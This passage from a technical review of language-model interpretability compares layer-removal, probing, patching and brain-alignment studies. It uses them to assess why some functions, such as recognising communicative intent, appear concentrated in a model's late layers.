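Mathematics scores may also fall after almost any serious damage to a model. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, a 2026 study of two models that combine attention with other mechanisms, disabled whole groups of components. GSM8K accuracy fell to zero in nearly every case, while scores on a test of factual accuracy usually fell by less than 6%. A large drop on GSM8K after removing a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer is specialized for mathematics, unless removing most other layers does much less harm, as in the experiments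 by Nepal and colleagues.

Shrestha and colleagues removed several layers and then trained all the remaining weights on GSM8K solutions written by the intact model. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before the removal, and Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. The remaining layers could relearn about two thirds of what was lost, so the initial drop greatly overstates how much of the ability only the removed layers could provide.

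### Layers that matter only together

Removing one layer at a time can also understate what a group of layers does. When Bick and colleagues disabled 10 retrieval heads in the full Llama-3.1-8B, its MMLU score fell from 68.1% to 61.9%. With 20 disabled, it fell to 38.1%. Choosing the right answer letter on MMLU therefore depends on heads whose importance is easy to miss when the others are still active.

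*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) reports a similar result for late layers. It examines mathematical sign errors, in which a model writes a plus instead of a minus or the reverse, and measures how far the score of the written sign exceeds that of the other sign. Removing one attention head never reduced this lead by more than 0.46. Outside Llama, removing one MLP never reduced it by more than 0.63, which roughly halves the odds in favour of the written sign. Removing a selected set of late MLPs together reduced the lead by 0.9 to 7.1 in three of the five models, more than removing random sets of layers did. A reduction of 7.1 divides the odds by more than 1,000. Several late layers can therefore jointly determine which sign a model writes, even when removing any one of them has little effect.

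## How much meaning can be read from each layer

Researchers measure how much of a text's meaning can be read from a layer by recording the activity after it and using that activity to sort or compare texts. Removing a layer instead tests whether the model needs it. The middle layers usually give better results than the last one, although how much better varies a lot with the task and the method used to read the activity. If a text's meaning can already be read halfway through a model, a cluster of units in the last layers isn't necessarily where the model works it out.

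### Every layer as a text embedding

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. Developers usually take it from a model's last layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested embeddings from every layer. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which process text from left to right; BERT, which processes it in both directions; and Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text.

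The 32 tasks come from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Ten are classification tasks, such as sorting customers' questions to a bank by topic. The other 22 include grouping scientific papers by subject, rating how similar two sentences are and finding duplicate questions. None is specifically about irony or deceit. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer gave better results than the last one. The gains ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

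Chance alone could explain why some earlier layer nearly always beats the last one, but not gains as large as 16%, or why the best layer is so often near the middle. If all 32 layers of a model were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the last layer would come first in only one of 32 tasks on average. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) repeated the 32 tasks on larger left-to-right models and found that performance peaked between 25% and 75% of the depth, 10% to 20% above the early and late layers.

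Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller advantage in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, which tested nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on 24 classification tasks. They averaged the residual stream over each text's tokens and trained a linear classifier on the result. Accuracy at 60% of the depth ranged from 1.1 percentage points lower to 1.3 points higher than accuracy after the last layer.

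The choice of tasks may explain part of this difference. A trained classifier can learn to ignore coordinates that are irrelevant to the task. Most of the other tasks that Skean and colleagues used compare embeddings directly, so every coordinate affects the result, including those that mainly help predict the next word. This puts the last layer at a greater disadvantage on those tasks.

The last layer was the best one in 23.5% of 383 comparisons by Batra and colleagues, mostly on small models that read in both directions. On average, it trailed the best layer by three points.

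The layer where meaning is easiest to read also depends on the prompt. Some methods ask a model to express a sentence's meaning in one word and use the vector at the last token as the embedding. *ReverseEOL* (2026) tested two such prompts on LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. The next-to-last layer was the best or close to it, while the last layer was always worse. These prompts ask for the meaning as the next word, so representing the meaning and preparing the next word are largely the same task. The communicative-intent texts of Tsvilodub and colleagues similarly ask for a label such as "ironic", so their late peak is compatible with a middle peak for texts that end without a question.

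### The dip in the middle layers

Skean and colleagues also measured how each layer arranges the tokens of a text. Their main measure is entropy, which is higher when the token vectors spread over more directions. Curvature is how sharply the vectors change direction from one token to the next. Other measures show how much an embedding changes when the text contains typing errors.

To compute it, they put the vectors of all the tokens in a matrix Z, one per row, and take the eigenvalues λᵢ of ZZᵀ. Each eigenvalue gives the total squared length of the vectors along one direction. Dividing by the sum of the eigenvalues turns these into shares pᵢ, and the entropy is

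S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If the vectors spread equally over four directions, S is ln 4, or 1.39. If one direction has a share of 97% and the other three have 1% each, S is 0.17. Raising e to the power of S gives the effective number of directions, which is 4.0 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

In Pythia, entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and then recovers. The dip is deeper in larger models, at least up to a billion parameters. BERT's entropy stays high throughout, and Mamba's curve is flatter than Pythia's. Among five image models, only the one that predicts parts of an image in sequence has a similar dip, so Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict each item from the ones before it. They suggest that the middle layers filter out noise and keep the information that matters for the embedding tasks.

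They support this by showing that entropy and the other measures correlate with task scores across the layers of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. But that model has only 24 layers, and both the measures and the scores change gradually with depth. Two smooth curves can correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. BERT is a counterexample to any simple link, because its middle layers also score higher than its last one even though it has hardly any dip.

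Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced the dip to a single token. Many models put a special marker at the start of every text, and in the middle layers its vector can become thousands of times longer than before. A vector that long dominates the entropy, whatever the other tokens do. Suppose a text has 100 ordinary tokens, each with a vector of length 1 in its own direction, and a first token with a vector of length 100. The first token accounts for 10,000 of the total squared length of 10,100. The entropy is about 0.10, or 1.1 effective directions, even though the ordinary tokens still point in 100 different directions.

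Removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B confirmed the cause. The token's vector stayed at an ordinary length, and normalized entropy remained at about 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. Attention heads also stopped directing most of their attention to that token.

The dip is therefore poor evidence that middle layers condense a text's meaning. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still think compression helps with embedding tasks. Repeating those tasks without the oversized first token would directly test whether it does.

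Their experiment with ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is more informative about meaning. A linear probe, which is a trained classifier, did best between 25% and 75% of the depth and then got worse. With the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to earlier layers, accuracy in the larger models stayed flat until about halfway and then rose. The best depth for the same questions thus depended on the method.

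### Facts that are readable before the model can state them

Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, found a similar gap for individual facts. They prompted Llama models about the first 50 chemical elements in 11 wordings, such as "The atomic number of Mg is". At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the atomic number from the vector at the last token.

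The probes predicted well from both the middle and the last layers. In Llama 3 8B, however, the logit lens probability of the token "12" rose only in later layers. The middle layers seem to contain the fact before the model turns it into a token.

The probes may partly recognize elements instead of reading numbers. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 70B, the 11 prompts about each element formed a tight cluster. If some prompts about magnesium were in the training data and others in the test data, a probe could identify magnesium and output the number it had learned for that element. Testing the probes only on elements absent from the training data would prevent this.

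Two comparisons show that the next word strongly shapes the late layers. A prompt such as "What is the group of Mg?" usually leads to an answer that begins with "The". After such questions, the element's group (its column in the periodic table) was harder to read from the late layers than after prompts completed by the group itself. The drop was larger in smaller models. Lei and Cooper also trained probes to read the group from prompts about the atomic number. These probes matched those trained on prompts about the group until the later layers, where they became much worse. A last-token map of the late layers may therefore miss information that was present in earlier layers but isn't needed for the next word.

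Lei and Cooper then tested whether the model uses this activity. They fitted a spiral to the vectors at layer 20 of 80 in Llama 3.1 70B, with each element's atomic number as its height and its group as its angle. For each element, they estimated a vector from its place on the spiral and the other elements' vectors, then replaced the original vector with this estimate.

With this estimate, the model named a number within two of the correct one for 35 of the 50 elements (70%). The share fell to 20% when the researchers shuffled the angles, and to 10% when they used a straight line with shuffled atomic numbers. This is good evidence that the model can use activity arranged in roughly this way. But a variant of the spiral reached 48% with prompts about plain numbers, so some of the structure may have little to do with chemistry.

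The intervention stopped working after layer 30, where the model began to answer with words that weren't numbers, but probes could still read atomic numbers from later layers. A probe's success at a layer therefore doesn't mean that changing the information there will change the answer. The later layers may still use the number, even though the replacement failed. Lei and Cooper changed only the last token, and they point out that the other tokens may already have determined what the model would write. The estimated vector may also have lacked details that the later layers use.

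### A shared space of concepts across languages

Several research groups have proposed that multilingual models first convert words of any language into shared concepts, then work with those concepts, and finally produce words in the required language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) found that a sentence and its translation produced more similar activity in models than two unrelated sentences did, and that this difference was largest in the middle layers. But this similar activity may play no part in how a model chooses a translation.

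Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Meanings Meet* by intervening on EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on European languages. They used a method that Dumas and colleagues had introduced. Suppose the model has to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers record its activity at the word for "mill" in prompts for other language pairs, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian, and insert the average at the Estonian word. If the model now answers "moulin", French for "mill", the inserted activity has changed the concept but not the output language. Activity that stored only the English or Russian word could not easily do this.

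The experiment used 256 pairs of concepts and averaged over as many as 42 language pairs. For most target languages, the model produced the inserted concept at least as accurately as when it translated that concept normally. Inserting concepts worked from early in training, though less consistently for languages with little training data.

Some of the apparent gains were not better translations. The French word "coin" means "corner", but the unaltered model often copied it into English as "coin". Inserting the concept made the model translate the word instead. In other cases, the insertion merely selected the one sense of an ambiguous word that the data set counted as correct.

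The method gives less precise information about depth. *RomanLens* (2025) gives an example in which activity for "elephant" is inserted into a prompt for "sun". Inserting it at layers 0 to 15 changes the model's answer to "elephant", but inserting it later leaves the answer as "sun", probably because later tokens have already collected the original concept from the word. The layer after which the insertion no longer changes the answer therefore marks where the model stops depending on the activity at that word, and the concept may have formed several layers earlier.

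The first and last layers have to be language-specific to some degree, since the input and output are words in particular languages. The results fit a model that represents a concept before the word for it. But the patching experiment covers only single nouns. A speaker's intent depends on the whole situation, so a model may need more layers to interpret an ironic remark than the noun "mill".

### Middle layers and brain activity

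Researchers also compare layers by how well they predict brain activity. Participants read or hear a text in a scanner, and a model processes the same text. The researchers then fit a weighted sum of one layer's activity to the signal from each part of the brain and test it on new material. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 fMRI studies, 22 of which used this approach.

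Middle layers usually predicted brain activity best, although the depth varied. In one reviewed study, by Antonello and colleagues, LLaMA peaked in relatively early layers, while OPT, an older model from Meta, peaked about three quarters of the way through. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) also found that middle layers were typically best at predicting activity in brain regions that respond to the same concept in sentences, word clouds and pictures.

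A good match means that a layer contains information that varies with the brain signal. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, or that the model and the brain arrive at it in the same way. Simple properties such as word length can contribute to a match, as can the number of coordinates available for the fit. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study by Lin and colleagues in which the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed when they were compared with untrained models of the same size.

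A model can also predict words well without closely matching brain activity. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained a BERT model to weaken this match. The match became significantly worse for six participants, but the model's language modelling did not. This makes it less likely that the match reflects something essential for predicting words.

The recordings also reveal little about the order of processing, because the fMRI signal lags several seconds behind the text and blurs neighbouring words. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that multilingual BERT predicted activity across a wide range of language regions in three languages. As its title indicates, the study challenges hierarchical accounts, which would link successive layers to successive stages in the brain.

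### Information that a simple reading can miss

A high score for a layer doesn't establish that the model uses the information there, as Steele and colleagues' probe for believed and real colours showed. A layer with a low score may still contain the information.

Experiments by Odonnat and colleagues show how much the form of the activity matters to a classifier. The rescaling before each MLP, which also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, adds no information about the text. Yet at 60% of the depth, classifiers scored 1.0 to 3.1 points higher with the rescaled vectors than with the residual stream after the same layer. In eight of the nine models, this gap was larger than the gap in scores between the residual stream at 60% of the depth and at the end. The residual stream after the layer also includes the MLP's output, which the rescaled vectors lack, but rescaling probably helps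 by preventing a few long vectors from dominating the average.

The last layer can also contain much more than a simple classifier finds. In *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*, Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026) trained a small neural network on the last layer of each of four models. It outperformed a simple classifier on the best single layer in 19 of 20 classification comparisons. In one striking case, with Qwen3-8B classifying questions to a bank, the simple classifier scored 48.1% on the last layer and 71.0% on the best layer, while the small network scored 81.4% using only the last layer.

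The last layer evidently still had the information needed for these tasks, though the same network might score even higher on a middle layer. On sentence similarity, the network did worse than the best single layer in all 32 comparisons. In Pythia-410M, it lowered the last layer's correlation with human ratings on the main similarity test from 0.39 to 0.26. A network can in principle learn to pass its input on almost unchanged, so a drop like this more likely reflects poor training than missing information.

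Ulanovski and colleagues' main method combined all the layers and beat the best single layer in every classification comparison. In Gemma 2 2B, all the layers contributed about equally to the trained combination. Since the residual stream carries much of the same information from one layer to the next, equal contributions don't mean each layer adds a separate part of the meaning.

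## Why some functions concentrate in late layers: the explanations compared

Communicative intent is the clearest case of a function that peaks in a model's last layers, but removing the units associated with it did no more harm than removing control units. Beliefs peak earlier, and removing the units associated with them caused specific harm. The table compares these results with the other cases.

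| Function | Study | Method | Reading position | Depth found | Result of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | AlKhamissi and colleagues | localizer | last token | clustered, depth shown only in plots | confirmed in all ten models |
| Hard arithmetic | AlKhamissi and colleagues | localizer | average | clustered, depth shown only in plots | confirmed in three of ten models, but not by Jamaa and colleagues |
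| False belief, ten stories | AlKhamissi and colleagues | localizer | average | spread across the layers | confirmed in four of ten models, but not by Jamaa and colleagues |
| Beliefs and desires | Tsvilodub and colleagues | localizer | last token | middle and late | confirmed |
| Beliefs in economic games | Tsvilodub and colleagues | localizer | last token | similar to beliefs and desires | confirmed, but language suffered too |
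| Communicative intent | Tsvilodub and colleagues | localizer | last token | last layers | not confirmed |
| Moral intent | Tsvilodub and colleagues | localizer | last token | different from the belief profiles | not confirmed |
| A character's belief | Zhu and colleagues | probe | last token | middle | steering changed the answers |
| Who believes what | Prakash and colleagues | activation patching | story tokens and last token | 0.25–0.65, answer fetched at 0.65–0.70 | confirmed |
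| Outdated belief | Sahin and colleagues | activation patching | last token | 0.60–0.73, answer fetched at 0.75–0.96 | confirmed |
| Choice among fixed options | Gupta and colleagues | tuned lens | answer position | options in the first half, choice later | confirmed by patching |
| Atomic numbers | Lei and Cooper | probe | last token | from the middle on | replacement worked up to layer 30 of 80 |
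| Written mathematics | Nepal and colleagues | removal of layers | none | 0.50 and 0.59 in Llama, 0.86 in Qwen | the removal is the intervention |

The rows differ in method as much as in function, so differences in depth between them may come from the method rather than the function. The four suites from Tsvilodub and colleagues are the exception, because they share the same models and reading position. A late peak has four possible explanations: the meaning may take many layers to compute, late units may prepare the answer, a difference that arose earlier may grow with depth, or the method may capture only the end of the process.

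### Meaning that builds on earlier results

A common view in the literature is that a layer can use only what earlier layers have written, so a conclusion that depends on other conclusions has to come after them. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky et al., 2025) describes early layers as holding low-level properties, such as the letters a word starts with, and later layers as holding higher-level ones that guide the model's behaviour.

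The view also correctly predicts the order of the two social functions, although Tsvilodub and colleagues don't argue this. If a model recognized "Great, we'll be early" as irony by noticing that Luca doesn't believe it, the model would represent the belief before the intent.

Csordás and colleagues found that some layers depend directly on earlier ones, sometimes much earlier. They tested this by subtracting one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, leaving the inputs of all other layers unchanged. But such dependence only sets the earliest depth at which a result can appear. Even if recognizing irony takes three more layers than recognizing a false belief, it could still be finished near the middle of the model.

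*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) predicts highly abstract features in the middle layers. It cites an experiment by Tigges and colleagues in which changing the residual stream in those layers was the most effective way to flip the sentiment of a model's output. Sentiment is simpler than irony, but both are judgements about a whole text.

The belief studies leave different amounts of room for a late judgement of irony. Llama-3-70B-Instruct has its answer word in place at a depth of 0.70. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the main heads that signal an outdated belief extend to 0.73, so a judgement that used their output at the last token would have to come in the last quarter of the layers. However, Luca's remark comes before the question, so the model can interpret the remark while processing it and copy the result to the last token later.

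If the late units hold the interpretation, removing them should lower scores on any test of irony or deceit, whatever words the answers use. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no drop specific to those tests. Their averages could have hidden a small one, so the result weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

### Units that prepare the answer

For the last layer, this explanation is partly true by construction. Only the output step follows, so the units at that layer's output can affect only the scores of the next word. But how the model uses this activity doesn't establish where it comes from. The last layer could still be the first to detect the irony and express it directly as a higher score for "ironic".

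Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how the role of activity changes with depth in two Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a layer's vector as a sum of a few features chosen from a large set. Applying the model's output matrix to a feature gives the 20 tokens it promotes most. If P is this set and T is the set of tokens in ordinary text that activate the feature most strongly, then

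input score = share of T that is also in P

The output score measures what happens when the researchers amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". It uses the promoted token that ranks highest in the model's prediction:

output score = (1 − r′/V) p′ − (1 − r/V) p

Here p is that token's probability, r is its rank and V is the vocabulary size. After the amplification, the probability and rank are p′ and r′.

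Arad and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen features in each layer. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. For example, a feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it moderately has little effect on the model's text. A feature in layer 22 promotes the word "hair" and has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero.

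We would expect this if late units raise the score of words such as "ironic". But the input score detects only features tied to particular words. A feature that responded to every kind of ironic remark would score close to zero, because ironic remarks have no fixed vocabulary. Features in late layers may therefore still reflect the meaning of the text, despite their low input scores.

Tsvilodub and colleagues do not connect the late peak with the labels that CommunicativeIntent requires as answers, but their published examples suggest a connection. The next table lists the correct answers in those examples.

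| Suite | Answers to target texts | Answers to control texts | Words just before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommunicativeIntent | ironic; deceitful | literal; meaningless | the same in every text |
| MoralIntent | forbidden | a bad idea | end in "was" in both |
| GameBeliefs | Nora is trying to cheat him | 0 euros | "believes that" in one, "will now have" in the other |
| LatentBeliefs | bowl; outdoors | earlier; yellow; freezing water expanded; wings | vary with the story |

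In CommunicativeIntent, the answer word always gives away the condition. A unit that does nothing except raise the score of "ironic" can therefore pass for a unit that responds to communicative intent. Suppose its value rises by two standard deviations on the 100 ironic texts and stays the same on the 300 others. The pooled target texts then have a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, while the control texts have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With 200 texts on each side,

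t = 1 / √(2/200 + 1/200) ≈ 8.2

This is well above the value of about 5 that even a strict correction for multiple tests would require. In LatentBeliefs, by contrast, a unit that raises the score of "bowl" responds to only a few of the 200 target texts, so the effects of answer words largely average out. The units that remain respond to something many belief stories share. This difference alone could explain why the belief units lie earlier.

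The minimum score, which keeps the lowest t across all pairings of target and control sets, is a partial check. A unit that only raises "ironic" doesn't separate deceitful texts from either control, so its lowest t is close to zero and this stricter method should reject it. But about two thirds of the selected intent units were the same under both methods. This is evidence that the shared units aren't tied to a single label, although they could still favour "ironic" and "deceitful" equally.

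The check also works only if the code handles signs better than the published rule, which could still select a unit whose value drops only on ironic texts.

The known results for MoralIntent fit the answer-preparation explanation. If the published example is typical, the right answer is always "forbidden" when someone knowingly endangers a friend and always "a bad idea" when someone has a fatal accident. Tsvilodub and colleagues don't state in their text where the MoralIntent units peak, only that the belief suites have a different profile from the others. Removing the MoralIntent units also did no specific harm.

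GameBeliefs fits the answer-preparation explanation less well. Its target answers describe someone's motives and its control answers are sums of money, so the kind of answer also distinguishes the two conditions. Yet its units have a profile like that of LatentBeliefs, and removing them did the most damage. This is only partial evidence against answer preparation, because units that respond to the word before the answer can lie in any layer and displace late units from the top 1%.

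Units that prepare a label should matter much more when the model has to produce that label than when it doesn't. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the intent units on benchmarks with other answer options, which would explain the missing effect if the units prepare labels. A better test would use new texts from CommunicativeIntent. If removing the late units severely impairs labelling of those texts but doesn't affect performance on other tests of irony and deceit, the units probably prepare labels. If performance drops on both, they more likely hold the interpretation.

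Researchers could also keep the stories but ask a different question, such as whether each scene takes place indoors or outdoors, with equal numbers of both in every condition. Units that help produce the answer "ironic" should then no longer be selected. But a model might not work out the irony if the question doesn't require it, so a missing peak would be harder to interpret than one that remained.

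The existing recordings allow a rougher comparison, between models with and without a chat template. In models with a template, the recorded token comes directly before the label. For the other models, the published prompt ends with the list of options, so the next word may not be a label. A weaker late peak in the models without a template would support the answer-preparation explanation, although the two groups may also differ in how well they recognize irony.

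Gupta and colleagues provide a way to predict where such units start. They define a model as switching from collecting options to choosing among them at the earliest layer where the permitted options are the tuned lens's top-ranked tokens. For CommunicativeIntent, this would be the first layer where the four labels are the four most probable tokens. Units that help choose a label should mostly be in later layers.

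### Differences that persist and grow

A distinction can arise in the middle of a model and still be easiest to detect in the last layer. Suppose one coordinate first separates ironic from literal texts after layer 16 of 32, with a gap of 0.4 between the means and a standard deviation of 1. With 100 texts per condition, t is 0.4/√0.02, or about 2.8. Later layers widen the gap to 2.0 by the end of layer 32, while the standard deviation rises to 1.5, so t becomes 2.0/(1.5 × √0.02), or about 9.4. If the gap and the standard deviation both grow at a steady rate, the values in between are as follows.

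| After layer | Gap between means | Standard deviation | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.13 | 5.0 |
| 24 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 6.8 |
| 28 | 1.6 | 1.38 | 8.2 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 9.4 |

If the cutoff for the top 1% of units is t = 8, this coordinate is selected only from layer 28 on. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, about 262 like it would fill the entire selection. The depth profile would then show selected units only in the last five layers, even though the distinction arose at layer 16.

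Research on features supports the idea that much late activity comes from earlier layers, though none of the localizer studies makes this argument. Laptev and colleagues traced features through the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. For each active feature, they looked for the most similar feature in the previous layer's residual stream and in the outputs of the current layer's attention and MLP. If only the MLP had an active match, the feature was probably new. After layer 18, such features became rarer, and most features continued from earlier layers.

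Two studies support persistence, with some qualifications. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) found that features in later layers closely match those in neighbouring layers, but that chaining these matches across layers became less reliable over longer distances. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that in larger models, neighbouring layers are more alike and features are active at more layers. A localizer should therefore count the same distinction more often in a large model than in a small one.

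But persistence alone would produce a flat profile. For a late peak, the gap also has to grow faster than the scatter, and the evidence for this is weaker. In Llama 3.1 70B, the second half of the layers tends to strengthen what the stream already contains, but strengthening everything equally leaves t unchanged. Csordás and colleagues also point out that most models are trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights and so discourages later layers from writing longer vectors to keep up with the growing stream. Contributions do rise again in the last few layers, where the intent units are.

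Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, show that not every distinction grows. They gave models 15 worked examples of a simple task, such as naming the next letter of the alphabet or the first item of a list, and recorded the last token. For each pair of tasks, they compared the variance within the tasks, v₁ and v₂, with the distance between the tasks' mean vectors, μ₁ and μ₂:

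D = (v₁ + v₂) / (2 ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

For a single coordinate with n texts per task, D has a simple relation to the t-test:

t² = n / (2D)

With 100 texts per task, a rise in D from 0.5 to 2 lowers t from 10 to 5.

This measure, summed over all pairs of tasks, fell through the early layers and rose again in the later ones in Llama 3, Pythia and several other models. The tasks were therefore easiest to tell apart in the middle layers, even at the last token. In a model with random weights, the measure was flat. Jiang and colleagues attribute the later rise to the model applying the task to the query and generating its prediction.

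The result also complicates the answer-preparation explanation. By their description, only the worked examples changed and the query stayed the same, so each letter task should have had a single correct answer. If so, a constant answer does not guarantee that late layers separate two conditions more clearly. But D covers the whole vector, while a localizer selects the best 1% of units, so a few coordinates could separate the conditions increasingly clearly even if the vectors as a whole do not.

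If the late units only continue an earlier difference, erasing that difference where it arose should also remove it from the last layers. Laptev and colleagues tested features in a similar way and found that removing a feature's closest match earlier in the model often switched the feature off. For matches in the previous residual stream, this worked much better than removing one of the five closest matches at random. Tsvilodub and colleagues removed all the selected units at once, so we can't tell from their results whether the late units depend on earlier ones.

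Researchers could also apply the localizer to what each layer adds. In the worked example, layer 16 creates a gap of 0.4 and each later layer adds 0.1, so layer 16 would stand out unless its additions varied much more than those of the later layers. Kryvosheieva and colleagues have searched the separate outputs of attention and MLPs for units that respond to grammar, so the method is practical.

### Reading position and the selection rule

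When the model works out a distinction at an earlier token, reading activity at the last token measures the layer at which the result arrives there. This could make a function look late even if the model finished the work several layers earlier.

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) shows how much the selected layer can differ between last-token reading and averaging. For English texts, last-token reading selected layer 25 and averaging selected layer 12 in a model called E2B, compared with layers 25 and 19 in a larger model, E4B. For Yoruba texts in E2B, last-token reading selected the earlier layer, 16, and averaging selected layer 23, but neither method was very reliable.

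The choice has less effect on whether a concept can be read. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the two readings by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the property scores higher than one without it. For sentiment, averaging raised AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.015 in three models, and no difference was significant after correction. Two readings can therefore work about equally well and still indicate different layers.

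The selection rule can shift the profile further. In the persistence example, a cut-off of t = 8 selects the coordinate only in the last five layers. A cut-off of t = 2 would select it in all 17 layers from 16 to 32, and the profile would be flat across the second half of the model. Whether a function appears late or spread across half the model could therefore depend on the threshold alone.

But the method was the same for LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent, so it cannot by itself explain why intent peaks later than belief. It could contribute only in combination with some difference between the texts, such as the answer words. Measuring activity at the end of Luca's remark, before the question appears, would show how much of the late peak depends on the moment of answering.

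The same method can also select units that affect performance. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also used last-token reading and a 1% cut-off, and removing their grammar units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop ranged from 20.9 points in a Gemma model to 0.8 in a DeepSeek model. They tested each set of units on new sentence pairs with the same grammatical contrast used to select it, so their selection and test tasks matched much more closely than CommunicativeIntent and the pragmatic benchmarks do.

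The explanations based on reading position and threshold predict that a change of method will shift the layer profile, but they don't predict what the selected units do. If reading at the last token misses the important layers, then removing units selected at earlier tokens, at those tokens, should impair performance at least as much as removing units selected at the last token.

### How far the explanations fit together

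Answer preparation, growth with depth and the choice of method can all contribute to late concentration at once. A model might detect Luca's irony in its middle layers while processing his remark. Attention would then carry the result to the last token, and later layers would turn it into a preference for "ironic", widening the gap between the conditions. Measuring only the last token would miss the first step, and the top-1% rule would remove weaker traces of the transfer. The measured activity would therefore peak in the last layers.

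The idea that the model needs many layers to work out the meaning fits less easily with the idea that an earlier difference grows through the layers, because they disagree about where the distinction first appears. Both could still hold for different parts of the task. The model might detect early that the remark doesn't match the situation and distinguish joking from lying only later. Comparing irony and deceit separately with the literal texts at each layer could help test this.

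Answer preparation is the most likely main reason that communicative intent concentrates in late layers. It explains why the units are deep, why the belief units come earlier, and why there is no effect on other tests. Growth with depth and last-token reading probably make the peak sharper. GameBeliefs is the main reason for doubt, and most of the argument about answer words relies on one published example per condition.

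The missing effect on other tests also needs some caution, because interventions may not be equally strong at all depths. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) amplified or suppressed single features in a model with 9 billion parameters. Even at the strongest setting, 2.7% of the features failed to respond at layer 20, compared with 46% at layer 36. A weak effect in a late layer can therefore mean that the intervention was too small. This is less of a concern when researchers set units to zero, since that removes a unit's whole value, however large it is.

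No single explanation accounts for every function. Answer preparation can't explain the language and arithmetic clusters, because the model had no answer to choose in those texts. The belief units sit in the middle and late layers, which is consistent with the model first determining whose view to report and then retrieving the answer. Removing these units also affects tests with many different answer words.
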